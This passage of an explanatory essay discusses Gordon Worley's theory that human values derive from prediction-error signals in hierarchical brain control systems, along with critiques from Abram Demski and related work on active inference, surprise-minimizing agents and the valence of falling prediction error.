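# Gordon Seidoh Worley on prediction-error minimization as the basis of human values

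## Worley's proposal and the ideas behind it

In a post dated 9 October 2019 (GreaterWrong, 2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes on AI and philosophy and then posted as G Gordon Worley III, proposed an account of human values in which "good" and "bad" are names for signals in the brain. In his account, the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, and the result feels good when the inputs match the prediction and bad when they are far from it. Worley published the idea on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for research. He hoped it would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in keeping with human goals and values.

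The profile *G Gordon Worley III* on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists Worley as founder and research director of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute, which applied the philosophical study of experience to alignment. He has since described the institute as dormant and turned to a book on epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

The post is the second of five in *Formal Alignment*, a sequence that aims to define alignment precisely enough to determine mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it. The first post's definition requires that the AI learn a person's values and that the person know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. Worley pointed out that hardly anyone was working on how to write down the human values the AI is supposed to match. His 2019 theory is an attempt to do this.

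### The trouble with watching what people do

The usual way to learn what a person values is to infer it from their behaviour. Value learning is the project of having an AI system learn people's values so that it can act on them. *Using information theory to tackle AI alignment* describes a system that takes information such as human behaviour and predicts the goal the human is really pursuing. But the same behaviour can have different explanations. Someone who buys a bar of chocolate on the way home every evening may value chocolate, or may have spent a year trying and failing to give it up. A household assistant with only the purchases to go on might conclude that this person values chocolate and start ordering it by the box.

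The purchases alone don't distinguish the two cases. The designers have to add an assumption, perhaps that people mostly do what they want, or that what people say when calm counts for more than what they do when tired. Philosophers and alignment researchers call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's real preference. Inferring any preference from behaviour requires one. Worley did not think any method could avoid such assumptions, but he wanted weak ones that rest on something physical and are unlikely to come from the habits of one culture.

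His other worry was the Goodhart effect, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it stands for when someone optimizes it hard. A school that pays its teachers by exam results will probably get better results, but its pupils may well be worse educated. Values inferred from behaviour are also a measure, and Worley expected a superintelligent system to optimize that measure much harder than any school optimizes exam results.

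So he looked for a more exact account. In his 2020 notes, *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he uses "values" loosely to mean "stuff people care about", including preferences, tastes, aesthetics and intentions. He thinks alignment probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of these things, though not necessarily a list of their contents. He also doesn't want to leave the discovery of that structure to an AI system, because people would need to understand it fairly well themselves to check the system's answer.

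### Prediction, feedback and valence

The theory draws on neuroscience, particularly predictive processing (which Worley calls "predictive coding"), the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and works to reduce its prediction errors. In the same month as Worley's post, *Waves of prediction* (Friston, 2019) called predictive processing a predominant paradigm in cognitive neuroscience, although Karl Friston is one of the theory's chief architects and so not a neutral source.

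The theory starts from a problem about perception. The brain receives only the effects of things in the world, such as light on the retina or pressure on the skin, and has to work out their causes, though many different causes could produce the same effect. It is easier to guess a cause, predict the signal it would produce, and compare that with the signal received. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, illustrate this with a teacher who finds a rude note written in blue fountain-pen ink. Three pupils own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher guesses that pupil A wrote the note, has A write out the same words, and compares the inks. The teacher keeps the guess if they match and otherwise tries pupil B.

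Prediction error is the difference between the predicted input and the actual input. In the classroom example, it only rules out one suspect. A brain has infinitely many possible causes to consider and can't try them one by one, so it continually adjusts its guesses about all its inputs. It does this at many levels at once. Low levels of the hierarchy track small, fast features such as an edge or a flicker, and higher levels track larger, slower ones, such as a friend talking. The brain weights each error by how reliable it seems, which Wiese and Metzinger call its precision. In thick fog, for example, an unexpected shape should count for little.

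An organism can get rid of a prediction error by changing the prediction or by acting on the world until the input fits it. Wiese and Metzinger treat such action as how an organism keeps its blood sugar and oxygen within bounds.

Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with that number, turns the heating on when the room is colder, and turns it off when the gap has closed. It is a control system, which means it compares an input with a target, called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. The set point may be fixed or change slowly. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action always opposes the deviation.

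Seven months before Worley's post, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander had argued on his blog that predictive coding and perceptual control share the same foundations. Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019) offers a glossary in which "prediction" corresponds to "set point" and "prediction error" to "deviation from set point". For example, suppose someone standing outside in freezing weather goes indoors. In predictive coding terms, the brain predicts a comfortable temperature, and going indoors reduces the large error caused by the cold. In control terms, the set point is "comfortable", and going indoors corrects the deviation. Alexander found the control version far more sensible, since a visitor to Antarctica certainly expects to be cold. Commenters on Worley's post also objected to calling a fixed target a prediction.

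Worley combined the two vocabularies. He pictured the brain as a hierarchy of negative-feedback control systems, each acting to minimize the error in predicting its own input. Some of these systems have set points that rarely or never change.

That leaves valence, the positive, negative or neutral quality of an experience. A warm bath after a cold walk has positive valence, a stubbed toe has negative valence, and the feel of a sleeve on the arm is usually neutral. Worley's next post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, takes much of its case for valence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that valence works as a common currency. Someone can choose between a concert and an early night, which have little in common, because the good and bad in each add up to an overall feeling that can be compared with the other. Carruthers also cites evidence that a single mechanism underlies both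 positive and negative valence. The painkiller Tylenol blunts pleasure as well as physical pain and grief.

### The theory itself

In Worley's proposal, a control system in the brain sends a positive signal when its prediction error is at a minimum, a negative signal when the error is at a maximum, and a neutral signal when the system has too little information to trigger either. These signals pass up the hierarchy into other control systems, and people describe the experience of this as "good", "bad" or "neutral".

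The theory's wording covers only the two extremes and the case of missing information. Worley mentions thresholds for good and bad elsewhere in the post, so there is presumably a cut-off between the extremes, but he gives no formula for it. No single control system contains a value in the everyday sense, such as loyalty or a love of music. Worley expected such complex values to come from the same simple mechanism applied over and over, with the output of some systems serving as the input of others.

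Worley gave two reasons when a commenter asked what attracted him to the view that distance from a set point is what feels good or bad. The first was simplicity. A control system that does anything with its input must at least test how far the input is from the set point, and Worley thought the burden was on others to explain why a signal of that distance would not be enough. His second reason came from Buddhism. The abhidharma, a body of Buddhist writing on psychology, holds that any contact with the senses is immediately followed by a feeling, which always carries a positive, negative or neutral judgement. Worley had noticed something like this in his own meditation. When he later met the idea of error signals in the brain, it seemed to him an obvious description of what he had experienced.

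### What Worley took it to explain

Worley goes through several familiar experiences, starting with mixed feelings. These occur, Worley says, when different control systems under the same hierarchy are receiving positive and negative signals at once, because some are producing less error and others more. For example, suppose a woman moves to a new city for a job she has wanted for years. Some of her control systems have a set point for this kind of work, and they send positive signals because their input is now close to it. Others have adjusted over a decade to her old street, her neighbours' voices and the light in her kitchen, and they send negative signals because their inputs no longer match. Both sets of signals reach the same higher levels, so on Worley's view her feeling is literally a mixture of gladness and sadness.

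The kitchen and the neighbours also cover two further items on the list. Familiar things feel good "by definition", Worley writes, because they are easy to predict, and when a familiar thing changes there is a feeling of loss. People who are hard to predict come across as creepy or, as he puts it with less nuance, bad. (People also enjoy surprises, as several commenters pointed out.)

In both desire and aversion, the brain detects that prediction error is high and takes actions that it predicts will lower it. They differ in whether the error is expected to fall because something happens or because something doesn't happen. When a man's body is short of water, the control system that monitors its water level registers a large deviation and sends a negative signal. His brain predicts that a drink would reduce the deviation, so he heads for the kitchen, feeling a desire for water. If there is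 a barking dog in the hallway, his brain may predict that error will stay low only if he avoids the dog, so he feels aversion to it and goes through the garden instead.

Worley's explanation of mental illness is broader and sketchier. He attributes it to several kinds of failure. Neurons may set the thresholds for good and bad in the wrong place, or set points may update at the wrong rate, so that they fit a person's past circumstances rather than the present ones. This might be why someone who grew up in a violent home still cannot relax in a safe one. The input, which for Worley includes memories and signals from other neurons as well as the senses, may also be faulty. Faulty input can cause constant error, or it can lead to predictions that look correct from the inside but have little to do with reality.

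"Good" and "bad" feel like natural categories, and Worley agrees that they are. He thinks they result from a brain interacting with the world, rather than being features of the world that the brain observes.

He acknowledged that this list proves little, and compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which is notorious for just-so stories, or explanations made up after the fact that sound right but are hard to disprove. He also said he couldn't run the experiments on which the theory partly depends, especially those testing whether the brain contains hierarchical control systems of the kind he described. He still used the theory because it seemed to be an adequate description of what the brain does. He argued that any better theory would have to agree with many of its predictions, so work based on his version could be translated into the new one. Until then, he proposed treating his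 theory as a provisional foundation.

### From error signals to values

The 2019 post moves quickly from signals that feel good or bad to human values in general. *Values, Valence, and Alignment* explains this step. Carruthers holds that valence represents value, much as a colour experience represents the colour of a thing. Worley thinks Carruthers has this backwards, because he explains valence, which is simple, in terms of value, which is complicated. On Worley's view, the brain computes a total from its many valence signals, and people call the experience of that computation "values".

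*Values, Valence, and Alignment* also puts this into a small mathematical model. Let *x* be a state of the world as a person perceives it. Each control system *i* assigns that state a valence, the number *v*ᵢ(*x*), and a further function combines these valences into a single number, *U*(*x*). The person prefers *x* to *y*, or is indifferent between them, whenever *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*). Worley says that the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, had already been promoting this sort of valence-based account of values for some time. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) have since made a related proposal in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*.

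With this step in place, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The brain is a hierarchy of control systems that minimize prediction error, or at least one can usefully model it as such a hierarchy.
2. The error signals of these control systems are valence.
3. Human values arise from valence.
4. It is therefore safer to read people's values from their brains than to infer them from their behaviour.

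Someone could accept that values arise from valence but doubt that valence has anything to do with prediction error. Worley came to separate the two claims. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, his "best guess" about what values are is valence, and his "best best guess" is valence as modelled by the minimization of prediction error.

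## Whether a fixed goal is a prediction

The dark-room problem is an objection to the first premise, that the brain works to minimize prediction error. A dark, quiet room is about as predictable as a place can be, so a creature that sought only low prediction error should find one and stay there, yet few people want to live that way. *The Problems with Prediction*, a scholarly discussion of predictive processing, treats the objection as a cluster of related worries. One is whether the theory has any testable content once its supporters apply it to everything. Another is whether they can specify where a creature's actions should lead it, if not to the dark room.

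Worley answered that some set points update slowly or never. Someone who lies down in a dark room will get hungry after a few hours. The control system for hunger has a set point that the room can't satisfy and learning can't change, so the error lasts until the person gets up and eats. In a later discussion, a defender of predictive processing gave much the same answer in terms of evolution, saying that the human body has built-in expectations of food, company and good health that nobody can unlearn by lying still.

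The answer works, but it changes what the premise claims. Worley clarified that each control system minimizes only the error in its own predictions of its input, and that a whole person may not be minimizing error at all. He suspected that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists mostly of similar control systems that can revise their predictions in response to evidence. He expected the rest of the brain to have more rigid set points, which evolution fixed because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce.

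### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and its sensor reads 16, so the error is 4. Heating the room to 20 would bring the error to zero, but so would lowering the target to 16, which would leave the room no warmer. A device free to do either would probably lower the target, since that uses no fuel. Fixing the target at 20 solves this small-scale version of the dark-room problem.

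A commenter on Worley's post thought that people in the thread were misunderstanding each other because of the difference between predictions and intentions. The commenter called a model of the future a prediction if someone adjusts it to fit reality, and an intention if someone adjusts reality to fit it. Either adjustment reduces the mismatch between model and world, but the commenter didn't want to use the word "prediction" when a control system can't change its model and has to change the world instead.

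The house might also have a forecasting unit that learns to predict the living room's temperature. If the boiler breaks and the room settles at 16 degrees, the forecaster eventually predicts 16 and its error is zero. The thermostat still has its target of 20 and an error of 4. Only the forecaster's number would be useful to someone who wanted to know how warm the room was going to be.

Worley accepted the point about wording and said he was happy to talk only about set points. He said he had probably picked up "prediction" in this sense from the literature, though he couldn't remember where. Scott Alexander had already equated the two terms in his glossary, and in an earlier post, *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, he had written that the two theories "seem to be groping at the same thing."

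The distinction matters, though, because predicting something and wanting it lead to different behaviour. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who became the theory's most persistent critic in the thread, argued that someone who predicts that a train will be on time makes plans that rely on it, while someone who merely wants it to be on time thinks about what to do if it is late. He asked why people distinguish goals from beliefs if both are fundamentally the same. Worley said he had no satisfying answer, but suggested as a first approximation that people notice goals through the outgoing signals that produce movement or speech, whereas beliefs stay internal. Demski replied that neither is closer to action than the other, since a person can have a goal so remote that they never act on it and a belief that makes them jump out of their chair.

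Two cases from other discussions of predictive processing make the difference clearer. In one, a man going out for the night predicts from long experience that he will drink too much, so he takes less cash and asks a friend to keep an eye on him. If people act to make their predictions come true, this prediction should have led him to drink. Worley could say that the man has one system that forecasts the drinking and a separate control system with a set point for staying sober, and that only the control system drives his behaviour. That seems a reasonable description of the man, but it is also roughly what people mean when they say he believes he will drink too much and wants to stay sober.

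In the other case, a defender of fixed predictions proposed that the brain very strongly believes it won't be hungry in an hour. Given that belief, a future with a meal in half an hour makes more sense than one spent reading a book, so the person goes and eats. A critic then imagined being stranded in the desert without food. If the brain believed it wouldn't be hungry in ten hours, the person could infer that rescue was coming and take a nap. People don't reason like this. The fixed belief somehow guides action but can't be used as evidence about the world, and the critic saw no reason not to call it a goal.

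### What freezing a prediction does

Demski raised a similar objection based on evolution. Many organisms get far less sex than would satisfy them, and sugar was scarce for most of human history. A set point that matched what people got would have been low. Evolution instead produced set points that helped people have descendants, regardless of their accuracy as predictions.

Demski considered two ways to keep the word "prediction" here. Evolution might have modified predictive circuits so that they made false but useful predictions. Or it might have kept ancient predictive circuits because it couldn't replace them in a single step. Demski thought the second unlikely. He thought the first was possible, but that it was a stretch to keep calling the modified circuits predictors.

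His next, more serious objection was about mechanism. Even if evolution froze part of a predictive network so that it always predicts plenty of sugar, it is not obvious why the rest of the network would start looking for sugar.

If an engineer feeds the house thermostat's target into the forecaster as an extra input, the forecaster always receives the number 20. A constant carries no information about whether tonight will be cold, so the forecaster learns to ignore it. Demski argued that the same would happen in a network of predictors. The parts that receive the frozen signal would stop using it, and any part that had to predict it could do so very easily. The network would be left with a stuck belief and no plan to make the belief true. A thermostat heats the room only because someone ran a wire from its error signal to the boiler, and Demski was asking what corresponds to that wire in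 the network.

Worley replied that he did not expect the fixed parts to be ignored, because he didn't think learning or error minimization was a goal of the whole network. He saw only low-level control systems interacting, some with more influence on behaviour than others because of their position. The neocortex, he said, might be capable of sophisticated learning but affect the rest of the brain only through narrow channels, which would stop it from "taking over" and turning people into true minimizers of prediction error.

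This is a plausible picture of a brain, and it meets the objection, since a fixed part with its own connection to behaviour doesn't have to be informative to neighbouring parts. But the sugar system then produces sugar-seeking because its error signal reaches the muscles, and it would do so whether or not anyone called its set point a prediction.

### Whether prediction can steer

A network could get around this if learning to predict well also led it to make the world more predictable. Demski thought that ordinary predictive learning would not have this effect. When a prediction is wrong, the learning process adjusts whatever produced it so that the prediction would have been closer to what happened. The process does not reward an output at noon for making the input at three o'clock easier to predict. He argued that this would require some part of the system to be a reinforcement learner,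 which learns which actions lead to reward, and that its reward would have to be low error in the frozen part.

The difficulty here is credit assignment, or working out which earlier step deserves the credit or blame for a result. A participant in another LessWrong discussion compared it to running a factory. Learning to predict is like finding the cause of a dent in a product, which managers can trace back along the assembly line to the machine that made it. Learning to act is more like explaining a fall in this quarter's profits. The cause may be the reputation the company got from shoddy goods it shipped two years ago, and managers can't inspect the part of that chain that runs through the outside world.

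One commenter thought Demski's argument was not quite right. Someone who expects the people around them to start singing "Happy birthday" is predicting the next moment but also, implicitly, the next thirty seconds, so the error signal that follows is partly about the future. The commenter agreed that such a system would not set out to make its later inputs easier to predict. But they tentatively suggested that it might still tend to produce outputs that made the future match the sequence it already expected, and that this could be enough for a prediction machine to double as a control system. Demski said that his thinking was shifting rapidly and that he was interested in the idea.

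Later work on language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, separates looking ahead from steering, two things this exchange conflated. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, such models do think ahead, because what comes later in a text helps to determine the next word. But their training is "consequence-blind", because the text already exists and nothing the model outputs can change what it has to predict. A system can therefore look thirty seconds ahead without any tendency to steer. The post notes that training is no longer consequence-blind when models learn from text that AI systems wrote.

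What a person does now changes what they see and hear next, so the "Happy birthday" reply is more plausible for people than for language models. It still requires a learning process that attributes the later fall in error to the action, and the commenter did not describe one.

Supporters of active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, have a more developed answer. They represent a goal as a probability distribution over future observations, which they call a "belief" in a technical sense. In one version, the agent assumes that it has succeeded, works out which actions would most probably have preceded that success, and takes them. This gives a fixed belief in success the connection to action that it lacked.

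Demski objected in a later discussion that the method produces strange choices. He imagined a video game in which a character can step north, south, east or west. A nearby chest brings success 10% of the time and otherwise destroys a narrow walkway across an abyss. On the far side is a box that always brings success, but reaching it takes thirty steps north in a row. The character knows all this and should obviously cross.

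Before it has made a plan, however, the agent treats every step as equally likely to go in any of the four directions. The probability of thirty norths in a row is (1/4)³⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Suppose that the chance of its opening the nearby chest is only 1 in 100. The chance of opening it and succeeding is then 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a plan given success is proportional to the probability of the plan multiplied by the probability that it succeeds:

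*P*(plan | success) ∝ *P*(plan) × *P*(success | plan)

The product is 10⁻³ for the chest and about 10⁻¹⁸ for the walkway. An agent that assumes it has succeeded will therefore conclude that it opened the chest, and will almost always open the chest.

Other versions of active inference choose actions by minimizing a quantity called expected free energy, and the example doesn't count against those. But it does show how broad the phrase "minimizing prediction error" is. As Demski noted, the agent in the game doesn't seek out dark rooms. It matches its actions to the ones it would expect given success, which is quite different from trying to avoid surprise.

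Another commenter, in a discussion of Friston, made a more general distinction between two kinds of algorithm. The first turns preferences into optimistic beliefs, corrects its other beliefs against the evidence, and then acts as it predicts it will. This is just forming beliefs and acting to get what one wants, with prediction as an implementation detail. The second plans ahead to keep prediction error low in its future observations, which might lead it to read a textbook or to lock itself in a dark room. Evidence that brains use the first kind of algorithm does not support the claim that they use the second.

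### One planner and several complaints

The most concrete alternative in Worley's thread came from a commenter who liked predictive processing but not his version of it. In the commenter's model, a single predictive engine represents the world and generates plans. Alongside it are older bodily systems, such as the hormonal control of hunger, each of which monitors one thing that mattered in evolution. Each system inserts an error signal when that thing is going badly, or when the engine is evaluating a plan that would make it go badly later. For example, a hiker who thinks about walking on past the last café feels some resistance before she is hungry.

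Demski asked how these subsystems get their influence. He argued that if the brain gave more influence to whichever subsystem was active when a reward arrived, greedy short-term subsystems would crowd out long-term ones. He compared this to politicians with short terms of office, who get no credit for policies whose benefits arrive after they leave. The commenter replied that Demski had the roles reversed. In the commenter's account, a single planner makes the plans and a committee of subsystems rewards or punishes them, so the subsystems don't need credit for planning.

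This seems to be the best reply to the frozen-prediction objection, because it explains how a fixed goal can affect planning. The hunger system adds an error to any plan that ends in hunger, and the planner looks for another plan, so the system doesn't have to make a network of predictors respond to a constant. Demski still wanted to know what was happening at the level of the learning algorithm, and the model leaves that open. It also gives prediction a smaller role than Worley did, which is to explain how the planner can tell that a route will end in hunger. The commenter said that predictive processing shouldn't try to explain everything about people, and that it must be stacked on top of older control systems. Worley expected something like it to be at work in those older systems too, and put living things in the same category as thermostats and steam-engine governors.

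### Is "prediction" the simpler theory?

Worley's main argument for his view was its simplicity. Demski agreed that a simple theory that fitted the facts would be convincing, but he did not think the word "prediction" made this one any simpler. If people minimize error relative to skewed predictions, a full statement of the theory has to list the skews, such as the predictions that they will be fed, warm and in company. If people instead minimize "some kind of error", the theory needs the same list, with each item entered as a set point. This second version also keeps all the machinery for passing errors around a hierarchy.

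Demski granted that one can always describe values, at least approximately, as minimizing prediction error by choosing the right predictions. But a description that can fit any set of values does not help anyone work out which values people have. He also thought that the predictive version favored the wrong behavior, since evolution would more plausibly have rewarded exploration than predictability.

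Worley answered that he still knew of no simpler mechanism than signals of distance from a set point. This is a fair defence of control systems, but Demski had already said that a hierarchy of controllers passing set points and errors to one another made sense to him. He just saw no reason to think the set points were predictions. Artificial neural networks also send signals one way and corrections the other, and engineers can train them to predict or to do something else.

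Worley conceded most of the point in this exchange. He wrote that it increasingly looked as though he had in mind "generic homeostatic control systems", which hold some quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. Some of these systems might learn in a way that resembles minimizing prediction error, and others might not. He still found the language of prediction useful, partly because it made his theory easier to translate into related ones such as Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping surprise low.

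So premise 1 is still plausible in a weaker form. The brain may well be, or at least resemble, a hierarchy of control systems that reduce their distance from set points. Some of these systems make predictions, and their distance from the set point is a prediction error, but this isn't true of the systems that control hunger or warmth. Worley can still ask whether people feel such distances as good and bad, because the distances don't have to be prediction errors for that to be true. But he can't count evidence for predictive processing as evidence for the whole hierarchy, and someone still has to find out what the set points are.

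### What the brain evidence can settle

The evidence for prediction is strongest in perception, where Demski said he basically believed the predictive account. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who is critical of Friston's wider theory, takes a similar position in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He thinks the cortex, together with the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), makes explicit predictions about upcoming sensory input and learns from the errors. For example, someone who sees a ball fall without bouncing will not expect a bounce the next time. Byrnes considers this uncontroversial in neuroscience, but he does not think it is true of the whole brain.

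Researchers usually look for prediction errors in the cortex by repeating a sound or picture and then changing it. Neurons often respond more strongly to the change. This could be a prediction error, but it could also be fatigue, because neurons that have just responded to one tone many times respond to it more weakly, while those tuned to the new tone are fresh. A good experiment has to separate the two, for instance by making the change expected and then leaving it out. Even a clear positive result would show only that the cortex makes predictions, not that the set point for blood sugar is a prediction.

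Supporters often cite a mathematical result that has a similar limit. Under certain conditions, a network in which each unit reduces only its own local prediction error can learn the same things as a network trained with backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. This makes it more believable that brains could learn this way, since neurons have access mainly to local information. But engineers use backpropagation to train networks for many different tasks, so the result doesn't show which objective the brain optimizes.

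The DishBrain experiment comes closer to the disputed question because it involves action. Researchers connected living neurons in a dish to the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Whenever the paddle missed, they stimulated the neurons with unpredictable noise. The paddle went on to hit the ball more often than chance would explain. One enthusiast for predictive processing interpreted this as neurons learning to act to avoid unpredictable input.

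A critic offered a more mundane explanation. If each neuron only adjusts itself to reduce its own error, a burst of noise will change its connections at random, because the neuron is adjusting to something it couldn't have predicted. The network then changes a lot when it plays badly and settles down when it plays well. That might be enough to beat chance without the neurons, individually or together, planning to avoid noise. The enthusiast agreed that this would be a crude way to learn, and claimed only that it works. The researchers had also chosen to make noise follow a missed ball, much as the engineer chooses to make a cold room turn on the boiler.

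## Whether low prediction error is what feels good

If people feel high prediction error as bad and low error as good, the most predictable parts of life should be among the best. A commenter on Worley's post, jessicata, pointed out that many predictable things are bad, such as dull routine, derivative art and solitary confinement, and that creative work and children are good even though they are unpredictable. The commenter asked what would falsify the theory if these examples didn't.

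Worley's fixed set points help explain why solitary confinement feels bad even though it is predictable, since a prisoner presumably has a set point for company that isn't met. It is harder to see what unmet need would make a novel boring when it is just like the last five.

For such cases Worley proposed a higher-level control system that counts the good and bad signals other systems send. It has a stable set point for how many bad signals to expect. When there are fewer than that, it sends a bad signal, which the person feels as restlessness. On this view surprise is still bad in itself, but a system that expects surprise sends a good signal when some arrives, so the mixture can be pleasant overall.

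This makes the theory consistent with jessicata's examples, but it could also have been made consistent with the opposite ones. If people loved monotony, Worley could have put the higher system's set point at zero. He told Demski that if the theory is correct, exploration must somehow consist of parts that minimize prediction error. That claim follows from the theory, so it can't count as evidence for the theory. Worley hoped that better brain scanning would eventually show how exploration works.

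Worley's account may be testable without a scanner. As he described it, the higher system counts bad signals regardless of their cause. Television static produces endless error, so it should relieve boredom about as well as a crossword does, but it does so briefly at most. If Worley replied that only some errors count, he would have to specify which ones.

In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark later suggested that creativity comes from the interplay between predictive brains and changing environments, which repeatedly "move the goalposts". For example, a composer whose audience has tired of last year's style has to find another one. This might explain why creatures that minimize error keep doing new things, but jessicata asked why the new things feel good.

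### Would evolution penalize surprise?

Demski's first argument came from reinforcement learning. Engineers often give an agent extra reward for entering states it can't predict, so that it explores and learns. Demski accepted that an agent that dislikes prediction error also has a reason to learn, since knowledge helps it avoid error later. But he thought this motive would always be weaker than that of an agent that likes unpredictability, so the first agent would probably explore too little. If engineers found it useful to reward novelty, evolution might have done the same, and Demski doubted that it had done the exact opposite.

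Two months after Worley's post, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested an agent that does the exact opposite. The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has visited during the current game. Each new state *s* earns the reward

*r*(*s*) = log *p*(*s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the model gave to that state beforehand. With natural logarithms, a state with a probability of 1 in 2 earns about −0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 earns about −4.6. The agent gets no reward for playing well, only for staying among familiar states.

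In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up in new patterns unless the player clears them. The low-surprise agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent that the researchers had trained directly on the game's real objective. Two novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. The researchers also put a simulated humanoid on course to slide off a cliff. The low-surprise version braced itself against the ground at the edge, while the novelty-seeking versions jumped off.

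Berseth and colleagues had chosen unstable environments, in which disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where less happens until the player acts. They also found the weakness Demski had predicted. In one maze, enemies pursued the agent and a safe room lay behind doors that moved from game to game. Looking for the doors meant more surprise at first and much less later, but the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a bonus for exploration. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's walking on a treadmill, though it made no difference at the cliff.

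So Demski's inference from engineering practice is weaker than it looked in 2019. People evolved among weather, predators and rivals, in a world surely closer to the unstable games than to the quiet ones. But the results don't favour a pure dislike of surprise either. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that can switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. Its feedback is the size of the difference between how unpredictable its states are and how unpredictable they would be if it acted at random. It can make the most difference by increasing unpredictability in a quiet environment and reducing it in a chaotic one. If evolution arrived at something similar, neither high nor low error would feel good in every situation.

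### Familiar habits and the weight of curiosity

Worley had cited the pleasantness of familiar things as evidence for his theory. Demski replied that almost any competent agent will appear to seek predictability, whatever its goals. Suppose a woman tries a dozen places for lunch and from then on goes only to the three she likes. Someone who saw only her receipts might conclude that she likes familiarity, when she actually likes the food. Demski didn't deny that familiarity has some appeal of its own. But people would return to what they know under nearly any theory of values, so their doing so is weak evidence for Worley's. Worley himself had complained that behaviour is a poor guide to what produces it.

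Demski's third argument was that if every other part of the brain works to avoid prediction error, a higher control system that works to increase it must either outweigh their combined influence or find a way around it.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let *e* be the amount of error a person experiences, and suppose the ordinary control systems together treat it as a cost of *e*. The curiosity system has a set point of 3 and a weight of *w*. The total cost is

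*C*(*e*) = *e* + *w*|*e* − 3|

If *w* is 0.5, the total penalty is 1.5 for an error of 0 and 3 for an error of 3, so the person does best with no error, just as they would without a curiosity system. If *w* is 2, the penalty is 6 for an error of 0 and still 3 for an error of 3, so an error of 3 is best. Below the set point, each extra unit of error adds 1 to the ordinary penalty and subtracts *w* from the curiosity penalty. An error of 3 is therefore best only when *w* is greater than 1, which means that the curiosity system outweighs all the ordinary systems combined. If there were ten ordinary systems, each with a penalty of *e*, the curiosity system would need a weight above 10.

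This all-or-nothing result depends on linear penalties. With squared penalties, the total is *e*² + *w*(*e* − 3)², and the best error is 3*w*/(1 + *w*), which is 1 when *w* is 0.5 and 2 when *w* is 2. Even a weaker curiosity system then raises the best error above 0, though never to the full 3, so "drowned out" may be too strong.

Worley could also say that the curiosity system has a large weight because of its position in the brain, as he said about the parts with fixed set points. Nothing rules this out, but the weight would then explain most of people's love of novelty, and it is hard to see what the theory would add to the statement that people want some novelty.

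### The level of error and its rate of fall

Demski conceded that he had overstated this last argument, because he didn't think human curiosity aimed at high error. He suspected it had more to do with how error changes. In his view, people like to make progress in understanding things. They dislike static because there is nothing in it to learn, and their enjoyment of an orderly thing fades once they have learned it. Music may hold their interest longer because it keeps setting up expectations and breaking them, often with a deeper pattern that explains the exceptions. He thought this was one aspect of human values, not a theory of all of them.

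Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, had already built a general theory of emotion on a similar idea. In this theory, valence is the rate at which prediction error changes, so falling error feels good and rising error feels bad, however much error there is. For example, the pleasure of a meal depends on how hungry the person was before it.

Suppose one person's prediction error over three moments is 2, 2, 2 and another's is 10, 8, 6. If feeling good depends on the level of error, the first person feels better throughout. If it depends on how fast error is falling, the second person feels good because their error drops by 2 at each step, while the first feels nothing in particular because theirs is constant. The first person might be a commuter on a familiar train, and the second a beginner whose violin lessons are starting to go well. Van de Cruys gives the example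 of a baby who wants to keep playing peek-a-boo until the game has become fully predictable.

However, a rate of zero is neutral, and solitary confinement is much worse than neutral. Van de Cruys adds an idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who argued that people feel emotion when their rate of progress differs from the rate they expected. Someone who expects error to fall by 1 at each step will find it unpleasant when error stays at 2. Someone who expects it to fall by 3 will be disappointed even if it falls from 10 to 8 to 6. This idea would explain why walking down a street, which involves constantly correcting small errors, usually produces little feeling. It also brings back part of the problem with Worley's higher system, because the expected rate is another number that a theorist can adjust to fit the case. Van de Cruys suggests that people learn these rates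 separately for different situations, so experimenters could at least try to change them.

Van de Cruys cites evidence that the first reaction of people and monkeys to a surprise seems to be negative, even when the news is good, though it is brief. Van de Cruys also cites a study that used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while the word spells a colour. A mismatch, such as "red" in blue ink, is mildly unpleasant, but people showed more positive feeling after solving a mismatched item than after a matching one. This is what one would expect if the size of the drop in prediction error matters, but Van de Cruys calls the evidence only suggestive, partly because it is hard to know what participants are predicting.

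The theory also has to specify which errors the brain compares. Someone who turns from watching a leaf in the wind to looking at a white wall goes from high error to almost none, so the theory implies they should be delighted. Van de Cruys proposes that the brain compares errors only within one kind of activity. Without this restriction, the rises and falls over a day would add up to the error at the start minus the error at the end, so the best day would be one that ended with looking at something as predictable as the wall. The restriction also means that taking up the violin doesn't count as a jump in error, so the later improvement is pure gain. But the theory still needs a way to tell where one activity stops and another begins.

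### What people choose to learn

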